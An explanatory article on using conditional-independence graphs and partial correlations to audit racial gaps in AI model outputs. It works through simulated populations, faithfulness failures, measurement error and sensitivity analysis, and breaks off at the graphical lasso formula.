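# Separating proxies from causes of group disparities in AI outputs with conditional-independence graphs

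## What a conditional-independence graph shows about a group gap

AI models that score, rank or describe people often give different average outputs for different racial groups. The group gap is this difference before any adjustment. In the United States, race is correlated with income, schooling, neighbourhood and health, so an auditor who finds a gap usually wants to know whether it arises through poverty and its correlates or would remain between people who are alike in those respects. Auditors can investigate this with a conditional-independence graph, which has a dot for each variable and a line between two dots unless the two variables are unrelated among people who match on all the others. The absence of a line between race and the model's output does not by itself show that the other variables explain the gap, although auditors commonly draw that conclusion and are sometimes right.

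In the 2010s, American health systems used commercial software to pick patients for "high-risk care management", programs that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one product's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records. The developers had built the software to predict how much a patient would cost in the coming year, and had left race out of the inputs.

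Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts, so an audit comparing those costs would have found little to report. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled people automatically, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

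The spending figures show how both findings can be true. Before any adjustment, Black patients cost more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they also had more active illnesses (1.9 against 1.2). With the number of illnesses held fixed, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, and with the specific illnesses held fixed, they cost $1,144 less. At equal scores, there is almost no gap. None of these figures is a mistake, so whether a gap "disappears after adjustment" depends on what was adjusted for.

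Obermeyer and colleagues name two channels, poverty and race itself, through which equally sick Black patients came to cost less. All the patients had insurance, but poor people still have trouble with transport, child care and time off work. Race itself acts through discrimination, mistrust of medicine and the way doctors and patients deal with each other. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. They do not split the $1,801 between the two channels. People hope to get that split from a conditional-independence graph.

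### Chains, forks and colliders

How holding a variable fixed affects a gap depends on how the variable is causally related to the others. A causal graph shows these relationships with arrows from each cause to its direct effects, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

If race affects how likely someone is to be poor, and poverty affects the score (race → poverty → score), then poverty is a mediator, a variable on the path by which one thing affects another. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives ancestry as an example in the lecture notes *Explaining, and Explaining Away, Inequality*. Americans inherit both their race and their class, so the two are correlated today partly because both depend on ancestry. A collider is a variable that two others both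 cause. Enrolment in the hospital program is a collider if it depends on both the score and a doctor's impression of the patient.

"Proxy" is a looser word than any of these. A proxy for race is any variable correlated with race, for whatever reason. A postcode is a proxy whether it mediates an effect of race, shares a cause with race, or both. We therefore can't tell from correlation alone what would happen to the gap if the variable changed.

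Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any further information about the other. A rule called d-separation identifies such independences from a causal graph. It applies to every path between the two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point. A mediator or a confounder leaves a path open unless it is held fixed, whereas a collider closes the path unless it, or anything it causes, is held fixed. If every path is closed, the two variables are d-separated, and the graph implies that they are independent given the variables held fixed.

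Selecting on a collider can make its causes correlated even when they are otherwise unrelated. Shalizi gives the example of college admissions. Suppose test scores and grades are unrelated among applicants, and the college admits people on the two combined. Among admitted students, a low test score is then a sign of strong grades, because a student with a low score needed strong grades to get in. The correlation is real, but test scores did not cause grades. Data on people who were arrested, applied for a loan or saw a doctor has this kind of selection built in before any analysis begins.

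Mediators raise a different difficulty, because the auditor must decide which effect of race to measure. Adjusting for a mediator removes a route by which race makes a difference, which Shalizi describes as plausibly "explaining away inequality" when discrimination itself shaped the mediator. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows that this choice can lead to different causal effects from the same experiment, even when randomisation has dealt with confounding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The effect was indistinguishable from zero when the candidates' other traits were forced to be equal, but positive when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

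### From correlations to a graph

The simplest way to hold poverty fixed is arithmetical. Fit a straight line that predicts race (coded 0 or 1) from poverty, and another that predicts the score from poverty. Then correlate what the two lines leave over. The result is the partial correlation. With R for race, P for poverty and S for the score, it can come straight from the three ordinary correlations:

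r(RS·P) = (r_RS − r_RP · r_PS) / √((1 − r_RP²)(1 − r_PS²))

The numerator of the partial correlation is the raw correlation between race and score minus the correlation that a path through poverty alone would produce. In an invented example, race and poverty correlate at 0.4, poverty and score at 0.5, and race and score at 0.2. Since 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2, the partial correlation is zero. If race and score correlated at 0.3 instead, it would be about 0.13.

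With more variables the analyst puts all the variances and covariances into one table, the covariance matrix, and inverts it. The inverse is called the precision matrix. If w_ij is its entry for variables i and j, then the partial correlation of those two, given all the rest, is

−w_ij / √(w_ii · w_jj)

so one inversion yields every partial correlation at once. For the invented figures, with each variable scaled to a variance of one, the precision matrix is:

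| | Race | Poverty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.19 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Poverty | −0.48 | 1.52 | −0.67 |
| Score | 0 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

The graph has a line between two variables wherever their off-diagonal entry in the matrix is not zero. Lines connect race to poverty (partial correlation 0.35) and poverty to the score (0.47), but no line connects race to the score. Because that line is missing, an auditor would report that poverty explains the gap.

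Partial correlations estimated from real data are never exactly zero, so analysts either test each one against chance or use a method such as the graphical lasso, which pushes small entries to zero. A missing line therefore means that the link was too weak to detect in that sample. At the usual 5% level, an audit of 100 people will typically miss a partial correlation below about 0.2, whereas an audit of 10,000 picks up anything above about 0.02. A small audit can make a gap look explained by other variables just because it has too few people to detect the remaining link between group and output.

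### Race is not a bell curve

The matrix gives partial correlations, but the graph is supposed to show conditional independence. Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables jointly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Race is a category, so a set of variables that includes it cannot meet this condition. Outside the normal case, *Partial Correlation and Conditional Correlation as Measures of Conditional Independence* (Baba, Shibata and Sibuya, 2004) concludes that the two have "no close ties". *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence* (Korn, 1984) shows that two conditionally independent variables can have a partial correlation that does not go to zero however much data one collects. Rank-based partial correlations have the same defect.

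The mismatch can add a false line to the graph or remove a real one. Suppose the score depends only on income, but the relationship is curved. A straight-line adjustment then removes only part of income's influence. Because the racial groups have different incomes, the remainder can correlate with race, which adds a false line between race and score. Or suppose race raises the score among poor people and lowers it among rich people. The two effects can average out to a partial correlation of zero, so the graph has no line between race and score even though the score depends on race.

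The method also works for some data that are not normal. Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, examined networks of yes/no variables. For four such variables linked in a chain, the precision matrix had zeros for exactly the pairs that were not directly linked, and they proved that the same holds for any such network shaped like a tree. But when they joined the ends of the chain to make a ring, the matrix had no zeros, even though the opposite corners of the ring are independent given the other two variables. Social data are much more like rings than trees, because income, schooling, neighbourhood and health all affect one another.

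Linearity matters more than normality for interpreting the zeros of the precision matrix. *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (Loh and Bühlmann, 2013) assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise, which can have any distribution. Under this assumption, the zeros still follow from the causal structure. A two-valued race variable with no incoming arrows is compatible with the assumption, but a two-valued outcome that depends on other variables, such as "arrested" or "denied", usually violates it, because a weighted sum plus independent noise generally takes more than two values.

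### Lines are not arrows

Even a perfectly estimated conditional-independence graph differs from the causal graph behind it. Loh and Bühlmann show how to derive the conditional-independence graph from the causal graph by adding a line between any two variables that share a direct effect, then removing all the arrowheads. The result is called the moralized graph. The extra lines appear because each pair of variables is compared with all the others held fixed, including the pair's shared effects (colliders).

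For linear systems the algebra makes this visible. Write b_jk for the direct effect of variable j on a later variable k, and σ_k² for the variance of k's noise. The entry of the precision matrix for j and k is

w_jk = −b_jk / σ_k² + Σ b_jl · b_kl / σ_l²

where the sum runs over every variable l that comes after both. The opening term is the direct effect. Each term in the sum comes from an effect that j and k share. If race has no influence on the score but both influence enrolment, the opening term is zero and the sum is not, so the graph joins race to the score.

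This can happen in an ordinary audit if the hospital's file records who was enrolled and the auditor adds that column to the graph because more variables seem safer. Suppose race and score are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with enrolment. The three-variable formula, with enrolment in place of poverty, then gives a partial correlation of −0.33 between race and score. The graph therefore has a line between them, which disappears if the column is removed. The graph doesn't show that including enrolment created the line, so the auditor has to know which variables come after the score and leave them out.

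A conditional-independence graph also loses the direction of causation. In both race → poverty → score and race ← poverty → score, race and score are correlated but become independent once poverty is fixed. The two graphs imply the same independences, so no amount of data on these three variables can distinguish them. Frydenberg found the general rule, as did Verma and Pearl (1990) in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. Two causal graphs imply the same independences if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined. The graph race → poverty ← score can be distinguished from the other two because poverty is a collider in it, which makes race and score independent until poverty is fixed and dependent afterward.

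"Poverty explains the gap" can mean that race affects the score through poverty (a chain) or that race does not affect the score at all (a fork). The undirected graph is the same for both, with a line from race to poverty and another from poverty to the score. In the chain, a policy that broke the link between race and poverty would close the gap. In the fork, race is only a marker of something else. The fork is implausible for poverty, because being poor does not change a person's ancestry, but it is quite reasonable when the middle variable is family history or region of birth.

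In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that, without extra assumptions, data from a world in which religion influences visa decisions can look identical to data from a world in which it does not. They recommend experiments, expert knowledge and open discussion of the assumptions. For race, some of the missing knowledge is easy to supply, since a score computed last week did not affect anyone's race. It is much harder to establish which came first among income, schooling, health and neighbourhood.

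### What each reading assumes

Two assumptions connect a causal graph to data, and an auditor leans on one or the other depending on whether the line is there.

Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, directly or indirectly, once its direct causes are fixed. Equivalently, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of the probability of each one given its direct causes. The condition justifies d-separation, the rule that two variables are independent if the fixed variables close every path between them. This assumption is reasonable only if the graph includes the common causes of the variables in it.

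Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel.

A line between race and score means that the two remain dependent when every other recorded variable is held fixed. The Markov condition then implies that some path between them is open, without assuming faithfulness. That path may be a direct arrow from race to score, but it may also run through a collider that the auditor has fixed, an unmeasured common cause, or an unmeasured mediator such as family wealth. A crude measure of poverty has a similar effect, because fixing the measure does not fix poverty itself. The auditor has to rule out all of these alternatives to read the line as a cause. Otherwise, the line is a direct edge only relative to the recorded variables.

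Inferring from a missing line that there is no direct effect requires a different assumption, namely that if one variable directly affects another, the two stay dependent whatever else is held fixed. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) calls this part of faithfulness adjacency-faithfulness. The algebra above shows how it can fail. Suppose race has a direct effect of 0.25 on the score, race and score each have an effect of 0.5 on enrolment, and score and enrolment have the same noise variance. The entry for race and score is then −0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the graph has no line between them even though race directly affects the score.

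Cancelling effects can also hide a gap from the start. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) describes a case with two mediators. In the terms used here, race raises one mediator by 3 units and the other by 2. The score falls by 2 for each unit of the first mediator and rises by 3 for each unit of the second. The effects through the two mediators are −6 and +6, so the groups have the same average score even though race affects it through both.

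Even if faithfulness holds, a missing line rules out only a direct effect. In the chain through poverty, the line is missing even though the whole effect of race remains. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, want auditors to distinguish between finding no causal path from race under a given specification and claiming that race has no causal influence. A single edit to a summary for management can turn the first statement into the second.

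The assumption that nothing cancels is usually defended on the grounds that exact cancellation is very unlikely. Loh and Bühlmann note that if the effects in a linear system are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact cancellation in the precision matrix is zero. Shalizi's notebook *Graphical Causal Models* describes unfaithfulness as needing an "elaborate conspiracy" among the distributions, one that almost any change to them would destroy. However, *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019) reports that researchers regard faithfulness as much more questionable than the Markov condition. Part of the problem is that even approximate cancellation can cause errors, because in a finite sample a dependence close enough to zero is treated as zero.

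Exact cancelling is a particular concern for AI outputs. Baer and colleagues call it unusual "except when variables are carefully constructed to do so", and a developer who trains a model under a penalty for unequal group averages does this by adjusting its weights until the routes from race to the score offset one another. The argument that exact cancelling would be an unlikely coincidence is a good one for rainfall and crop yields, but it is much weaker for a product whose makers have already worked on its group gap.

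## Simulated cases where the true causes are known

With real records, an auditor can rarely check a graph, because nobody knows the true causes. In a simulated population, whoever builds the simulation chooses the causes, so mistakes in the graph are easy to see. The examples here involve race (R), poverty (P) and a model's score (S), each rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Race takes two values, with equally large groups. Race and poverty correlate at 0.4 in every example, which puts the groups 0.8 standard deviations apart in poverty.

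In the simplest case the score depends on poverty and on nothing else related to race:

S = 0.6P + noise

The noise stands for the model's other inputs. Race and score correlate at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the groups' average scores differ by about half a standard deviation. The partial correlation given poverty is zero, because its numerator is 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.6. The graph therefore has no line between race and score, and an auditor would be right to report that poverty explains the gap. Small changes to this population would make the same report wrong.

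### Poverty measured with error

Auditors do not have poverty itself. They have a record of it, such as last year's income or whether someone receives benefits. Statisticians use the word reliability for the share of a measure's variance that comes from the thing it is supposed to measure. Suppose the poverty record has a reliability of 0.7 and the rest is random error. The error multiplies each of the record's correlations by √0.7, or about 0.84. Race and recorded poverty then correlate at 0.335, and recorded poverty and the score at 0.502. Race and the score still correlate at 0.24, so the partial correlation is

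(0.24 − 0.335 × 0.502) / √((1 − 0.112)(1 − 0.252)) = 0.072 / 0.815 ≈ 0.088

The graph now has an edge between race and the score, although the model does not use race. The edge appears because people with the same recorded poverty can differ in true poverty. The best estimate of a person's true poverty lies between their recorded poverty and their group's average, and the group averages differ. Among people with the same recorded poverty, members of the poorer group are therefore slightly poorer on average, and the score depends on true poverty.

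With about 500 records, a partial correlation of 0.088 sits right at the usual 5% threshold, so an audit of that size reports the false line about half the time. With 1,000 records it does so four times in five, and with 10,000 almost always. A better measure delays the problem without removing it:

| Reliability of the poverty record | Partial correlation of race and score | Records at which it reaches the 5% threshold |
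|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 3,900 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 490 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 150 |

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Adjusting for the actual temperature removed the correlation (−0.02), but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a false but statistically significant link 92% of the time.

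Collecting more data makes this worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level would find a link that does not exist. With 300 records, underlying correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider good, the rate was 9%. With 30,000 records and correlations of only 0.2, it was 25% at the same reliability and 76% at a reliability of 0.4. Audits of commercial models often have tens of thousands of records, so we should expect them to show a faint line between race and the output even if race has no direct effect on it.

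Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error explicitly. In this example, an auditor who knows that the reliability is 0.7 can divide the record's two correlations by 0.84, the square root of 0.7. This recovers 0.4 and 0.6 and removes the false line. If the auditor wrongly assumes a reliability of 0.8, a partial correlation of 0.04 remains. The correction therefore depends on an accurate reliability figure, which for something like poverty is itself an estimate.

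### Effects that cancel

Now suppose that the developer trains the model to give both groups the same average score. One solution is to subtract exactly what poverty adds to the gap:

S = 0.6P − 0.24R + noise

The raw correlation between race and score is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. Poverty and score correlate at 0.6 − 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.504, and the partial correlation of race and score given poverty is about −0.25. Race and score are independent even though two open paths connect them, because the effects along those paths cancel. The training was designed to produce this cancellation, which violates faithfulness.

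Race and the score are completely independent here. Poverty in this population is 0.4R plus its own noise, and substituting that into the formula cancels race out of the score. The two groups therefore have the same average score, the same spread and the same share of very high scores. No test that uses only race and the score could detect that the model uses race, however many records it had.

The conditional-independence graph gets this case right because it compares people who are equally poor. An auditor who finds no raw gap and stops there gets it wrong, and so does some causal-discovery software. The PC algorithm, the best-known example, deletes the line between two variables once it finds any set of controls that makes them independent. It starts with no controls, so it would delete the line between race and score. Because race and score become dependent when poverty is held fixed,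 it would then classify poverty as a collider and draw race → poverty ← score, which would mean that the score makes people poor.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) uses a similar case to argue that equal averages are not enough. Someone tries to repair a biased policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged race until the averages match. This does not help the members whose scores stay the same. The paper's method therefore searches the model for any component that both correlates with the protected attribute and strongly influences the output. It uses the squared correlation for the first test and, for the second, the component's variance as a share of the output's. In the example above, the component 0.6P has a squared correlation with race of 0.16 and an influence of 0.36, while the finished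 score has a squared correlation of zero. The method finds the proxy, but it requires the model's weights, which an outside auditor often lacks.

The line can also disappear when the model does use race. Let the score be

S = 0.5P + 0.10R − 0.25W + noise

where W is an input that the developer has and the auditor does not, and W = 0.4R + noise. Race adds 0.10 to the score directly and takes away 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 through W. The correlations in the auditor's file are 0.4 for race and poverty, 0.5 for poverty and score, and 0.2 for race and score. These are the same three numbers as in the invented example of the previous section, where race had no direct link to the score. The precision matrix is the same, the graph is the same, and the auditor again reports that poverty explains the gap. If someone added W to the file, a partial correlation of 0.10 would appear between race and the score.

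A more general test could detect some cancellations. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) describes a system of three variables in which X₂ = X₁ + noise and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + noise. The direct effect of X₂ on X₃ offsets the association due to their common cause, X₁, so their correlation is zero. But if the noise is not bell-shaped, X₂ and X₃ remain dependent, and a general test of independence can detect this. The paper also gives an example where a direct effect shows up in the partial correlations even though the two variables are conditionally independent, so general tests are not strictly better than partial correlations. Neither would help in the example with W, because race drops out of the formula for the score once poverty is fixed.

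### A hidden cause of poverty and the score

In the last simulated population, neither race nor poverty affects the score. An unmeasured variable U, say chronic illness, makes people poorer (with a weight of 0.5) and raises their score (0.6). Race also affects poverty, with the usual weight of 0.4, but is unrelated to illness. Race and score are therefore uncorrelated, and an auditor who controlled for nothing would correctly conclude that race has no effect on the score.

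Adjusting for poverty spoils it. Poverty and score correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the partial correlation of race and score is

(0 − 0.4 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.16)(1 − 0.09)) ≈ −0.14

Poverty is a collider in this simulation because both race and illness cause it. Among equally poor people, those from the richer group are more likely to be poor because they are ill, and illness raises the score. This produces a false line between race and the score, which is statistically significant with about 200 records. The model would then appear to mark down the poorer group.

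| Population | Raw correlation of race and score | Partial correlation given recorded poverty | Does race directly affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score depends on poverty alone | 0.24 | 0 | No |
| Same, with poverty measured at reliability 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.09 | No |
| Model trained to equalise group averages | 0 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Offsetting input missing from the file | 0.20 | 0 | Yes |
| Hidden illness causes poverty and raises the score | 0 | −0.14 | No |

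Reading a line as "race is used" and a missing line as "race is not used" gives the right answer in two of these five populations. The examples were chosen to cause trouble, so that proportion isn't meaningful. However, an auditor can't tell from the records alone which population they came from. For instance, a model with S = 0.36P − 0.14R + noise uses race to equalise the averages, yet it yields the same three correlations as the population with the hidden illness.

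### How often effects nearly cancel

In an audit with a limited number of records, effects that nearly cancel can mislead as badly as effects that cancel exactly. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often such near-failures of faithfulness occur. They generated 10,000 random causal graphs at each of several densities, drew every effect at random between −1 and 1, and checked whether any partial correlation that should be nonzero fell below a threshold. In graphs of ten variables, each linked to two others on average, this happened in nearly all cases at a threshold of 0.1, about 90% at 0.01, and about 70% at 0.001. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.01 takes roughly 38,000 records, and detecting one of 0.001 takes nearly 4 million.

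How often near-failures occur depends on the shape of the graph. In a tree, only one route connects any two variables, so effects cannot cancel out, and near-failures become much rarer if all the effects are large. When many parallel routes connect two variables, large effects hardly help, since they can offset each other as easily as small ones. For ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, Uhler and colleagues prove that near-failures make up at least 37% of cases when the variables form a single ring. When two variables are connected through the other eight in parallel, their formula gives more than 99.9%. A graph in which race affects a score through income, schooling, neighbourhood and health looks rather like the parallel case.

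These figures should worry auditors less than they worry developers of causal discovery software. A graph counts as a near-failure if any one of very many partial correlations is too small, whereas an auditor cares about one pair of variables. The auditor also knows that race comes first and the score last. Uhler and colleagues point out that a known time order removes the problem in their three-variable example, because one then only has to test whether each direct effect is zero. The formula for the precision matrix in the previous section leads to the same conclusion, because its extra terms vanish if the file contains nothing later than the score. In a linear system with every relevant variable recorded and measured well, a missing line between race and score means that the direct effect is too small to detect.

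Including "every relevant variable" matters a great deal. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) studied what happens when a relevant variable is hidden, using smoking as an example. Suppose smoking raises a measure of later disease with a weight of 0.72, while a hidden factor raises smoking with a weight of 0.9 and lowers disease with a weight of 0.8. Because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the two influences cancel, and smoking and disease are uncorrelated even though smoking has a large effect. Faithfulness rules out this exact case but allows cases arbitrarily close to it.

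A method is pointwise consistent if, in any one population that obeys the assumptions, it eventually gets the right answer as records accumulate. It is uniformly consistent if some number of records is enough for all such populations at once. Robins and colleagues proved that when hidden common causes are possible, causal discovery methods based on faithfulness can be pointwise consistent but never uniformly consistent. This holds even if the time order is known and more variables are measured, as long as some hidden cause might remain. An auditor therefore cannot say "with 50,000 records, the chance of wrongly clearing the model is below 5%" without assuming something about what is missing from the file.

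Even so, the methods examined are more cautious than an auditor who takes a line that remains in the graph as proof that the model uses race. When the methods allow for hidden causes, they draw a causal conclusion only from independence, and return "no conclusion" when two variables are dependent.

Researchers have responded to this result mostly by replacing faithfulness with an assumption that also limits near-cancellation. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) recovers the stronger guarantee this way, though Uhler and colleagues note that the answer is then "undecidable" in some cases. An earlier version for linear models requires the correlation between two variables to be at least a fixed fraction k of the effect of one on the other. A model trained to equalise group averages violates this requirement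 for every value of k, because group still affects the output even though the two are uncorrelated.

The most interesting recent proposal is probably *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026). Soares and colleagues observe that no data can distinguish approximate failures of faithfulness from exact ones without stronger assumptions. They replace faithfulness with "naturalness", the assumption that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal dependence behind it. The assumption leaves open how tight the limit is, so they estimate it from earlier randomised experiments on problems of the same kind, such as drug trials at similar hospitals. The method then gives a range for the effect, whereas older methods gave a yes or no. It suits AI audits in one respect, since experiments on a model are easy if the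 auditor can run it. But the limit has to come from comparable models. If it came from models that hadn't been adjusted for fairness, the results would be much too optimistic for a model that had been adjusted.

Avoiding independence tests altogether doesn't solve the problem either. Some methods infer causal directions from non-normal noise or curved relationships. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that noise can be almost normal and curves almost straight, which makes the information that distinguishes one graph from its rivals too weak to use.

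### Testing independence when poverty is continuous

The examples so far have been linear. An auditor who doubts that real relationships are linear might want a test of conditional independence that assumes nothing about their shape. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test of this kind exists if "assumes nothing" is taken literally. Suppose the variable held fixed is continuous, like income, and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every population where conditional independence holds. Then it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time in every population where dependence exists, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

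He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, explain the result with a contrived example. Suppose we add the thirtieth decimal digit of a number C to two other variables. The two will look strongly related even among cases with nearly the same C. Yet they are conditionally independent given C, because C, read to thirty decimals, accounts for the whole relationship. A test that never wrongly detects dependence in such a population must also miss real dependence that looks just like it.

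The problem disappears when the variable held fixed takes only a few values. Shah and Peters note that the analyst can then test for ordinary independence within each value and combine the results. Race having only two values doesn't help, because the condition applies to the controls. An auditor could sort people into income bands, but bands measure income coarsely, and this reintroduces measurement error. In the first population above, if poverty follows a bell curve within each group, splitting it at the median and adjusting for "poor" or "not poor" leaves a partial correlation of about 0.09 between race and the score, slightly worse than adjusting for a continuous record with a reliability of 0.7. Using more bands reduces the error but leaves fewer people in each.

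Shah and Peters suggest predicting race and the score separately from the controls, using whatever flexible method works best, and then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Their statistic, the generalised covariance measure, is a partial correlation that uses fitted curves instead of straight lines. Its error rate stays at the chosen level if the predictions improve fast enough as the number of records grows. This fixes the false lines in the graph that curved relationships cause. The test can still miss opposite effects of race among poor and rich people because they can average out, although a later version weights people according to their controls and can find some of these cases.

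In a study of popular conditional-independence tests based on kernels, which are measures of similarity between data points, He and colleagues traced the false alarms to ordinary errors in the prediction step. They doubt that such tests fail in practice because of populations constructed to fool them. If the analyst knew the true averages of both variables at each value of the controls, a valid test with real power to detect dependence would exist. The researchers also found that no setting avoids a tradeoff, because detecting dependence requires a well-chosen kernel for the controls, but choosing it well tends to raise the rate of false alarms.

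*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) showed that no test can reliably detect every dependence, even if its false-alarm rate only has to settle at 5% eventually in each population, and the sample size this takes can differ between populations. Most everyday tests guarantee no more than this. For any such test, there are dependent populations in which it hardly ever detects the dependence. However, Sutherland also constructed a test that does better than chance against every kind of dependence and is eventually certain to detect any dependence above a size chosen in advance. An auditor should want roughly this anyway, because data can support the claim that any dependence is below a given size, but not the claim that there is none.

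Other solutions require knowing or assuming something about the data. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists two already in use: knowing how one variable is distributed given the controls, and assuming that this distribution changes smoothly. It proposes a third, assuming that the relationship runs in one direction only, which is often believable for poverty and a risk score.

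### How strong would a missing variable have to be?

No test handles variables missing from the data. Robins and colleagues end by listing three options: measure more of the likely confounders, keep using methods that have weaker guarantees, or calculate how the answer would change with different amounts of hidden confounding. They call all three controversial. The third, sensitivity analysis, has become the standard response.

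Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, boil it down to a number that an auditor can report beside each line in the graph. The robustness value is the share of the remaining variance that an unmeasured variable would have to explain, in both race and the score, to bring the adjusted link to zero. "Remaining" means after the recorded variables have done their part. With r for the partial correlation,

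f² = r² / (1 − r²)

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For the false line caused by measurement error, r is 0.088, f² is 0.0079, and the robustness value is about 0.085. An unmeasured variable that explained 8.5% of what is left of race and 8.5% of what is left of the score would account for the whole line. (Nothing in an adult's life causes their race, but the variable only has to be correlated with race among people whose recorded poverty is the same.)

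In this population, the missing variable is known to be true poverty, which the record captures imperfectly. True poverty explains about 5.4% of the remaining variance in race and 13.8% of that in the score, which is exactly enough to remove the line between them. The first figure is below the robustness value of 8.5% and the second is above it. The robustness value applies to a variable related equally to race and the score, so a variable with a weaker link to race can still remove the line if its link to the score is strong enough.

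Whether 8.5% is a lot depends on what might be missing. Researchers often compare it with how much the recorded variables explain, which the R package *sensemakr* calculates using Cinelli and Hazlett's methods. If recorded schooling explains 10% of the remaining variation on both sides, it is hard to be confident that unrecorded family wealth explains less than 8.5%. This comparison needs care because schooling and wealth are related. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the recorded controls are correlated with the missing variables, as they nearly always are in data on race and poverty.

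A larger robustness value does not prove that an effect is real. The false line produced by the hidden illness has a value of 0.13, higher than that of the false line produced by measurement error. The genuine line in the model with equalised averages has a value of 0.23. An auditor who saw only these values would have some reason to worry most about the model with the genuine line, but could not be sure that this was the right choice.

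Sensitivity analysis is less often applied to missing lines, though it would be just as useful there. The robustness value is always zero when the partial correlation is zero, so the auditor should instead calculate how large an effect an omitted variable could hide. In the example with the offsetting input, W explains 14% of the remaining variation in race and 7% of the remaining variation in the score, which is enough to hide a partial correlation of 0.10. An auditor therefore can't rule out an effect of that size without ruling out an omitted input as strong as W.

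### A simulated hiring test

Luo's *Detecting Training Data Biases* (2023) tested several of these methods on data with known causes. Because it is an undergraduate honours thesis from Emory University and uses a handful of simulated datasets, its results carry much less weight than the theorems above. It is still worth examining because it uses the graph as many auditors would and reaches a conclusion many would find natural.

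Luo simulated a case in which an employer hiring bodyguards needs strength and uses height as a stand-in for it, which raises the question of whether height is an unfair proxy for gender. The simulation gave 800 people a gender, strength, height, household income, age, education and race. In the "biased" dataset, the formula for height differed between men and women. In the "unbiased" dataset, the formula was the same for both and used strength, age and race, so gender could affect height only through other variables. Men were stronger on average in both datasets.

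The starting point was the Input Accountability Test, which Bartlett and colleagues derived from American employment law. The law lets an employer use a measure that disadvantages a group if the measure serves a legitimate business need. The test applies this rule using two regressions. To test height as a proxy for strength, the analyst predicts height from strength, then checks whether gender predicts the part of height that strength does not explain. If gender predicts it at the 5% significance level, height fails the test and should not go into the model.

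Luo objected that a company acting in bad faith could add the square and cube of strength to the first regression until it left hardly any of the variation in height unexplained. Luo also objected that the test holds only strength fixed, so height would fail if it were related to gender through another variable, such as household income. As alternatives, Luo suggested a multiple regression that predicts height from gender, strength and all the background variables together, or the graphical lasso.

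The graphical lasso estimates the precision matrix Θ from the sample covariance matrix C. It chooses the Θ that makes the following as large as possible:

log det Θ − tr(CΘ) − ρ Σ |Θᵢⱼ|

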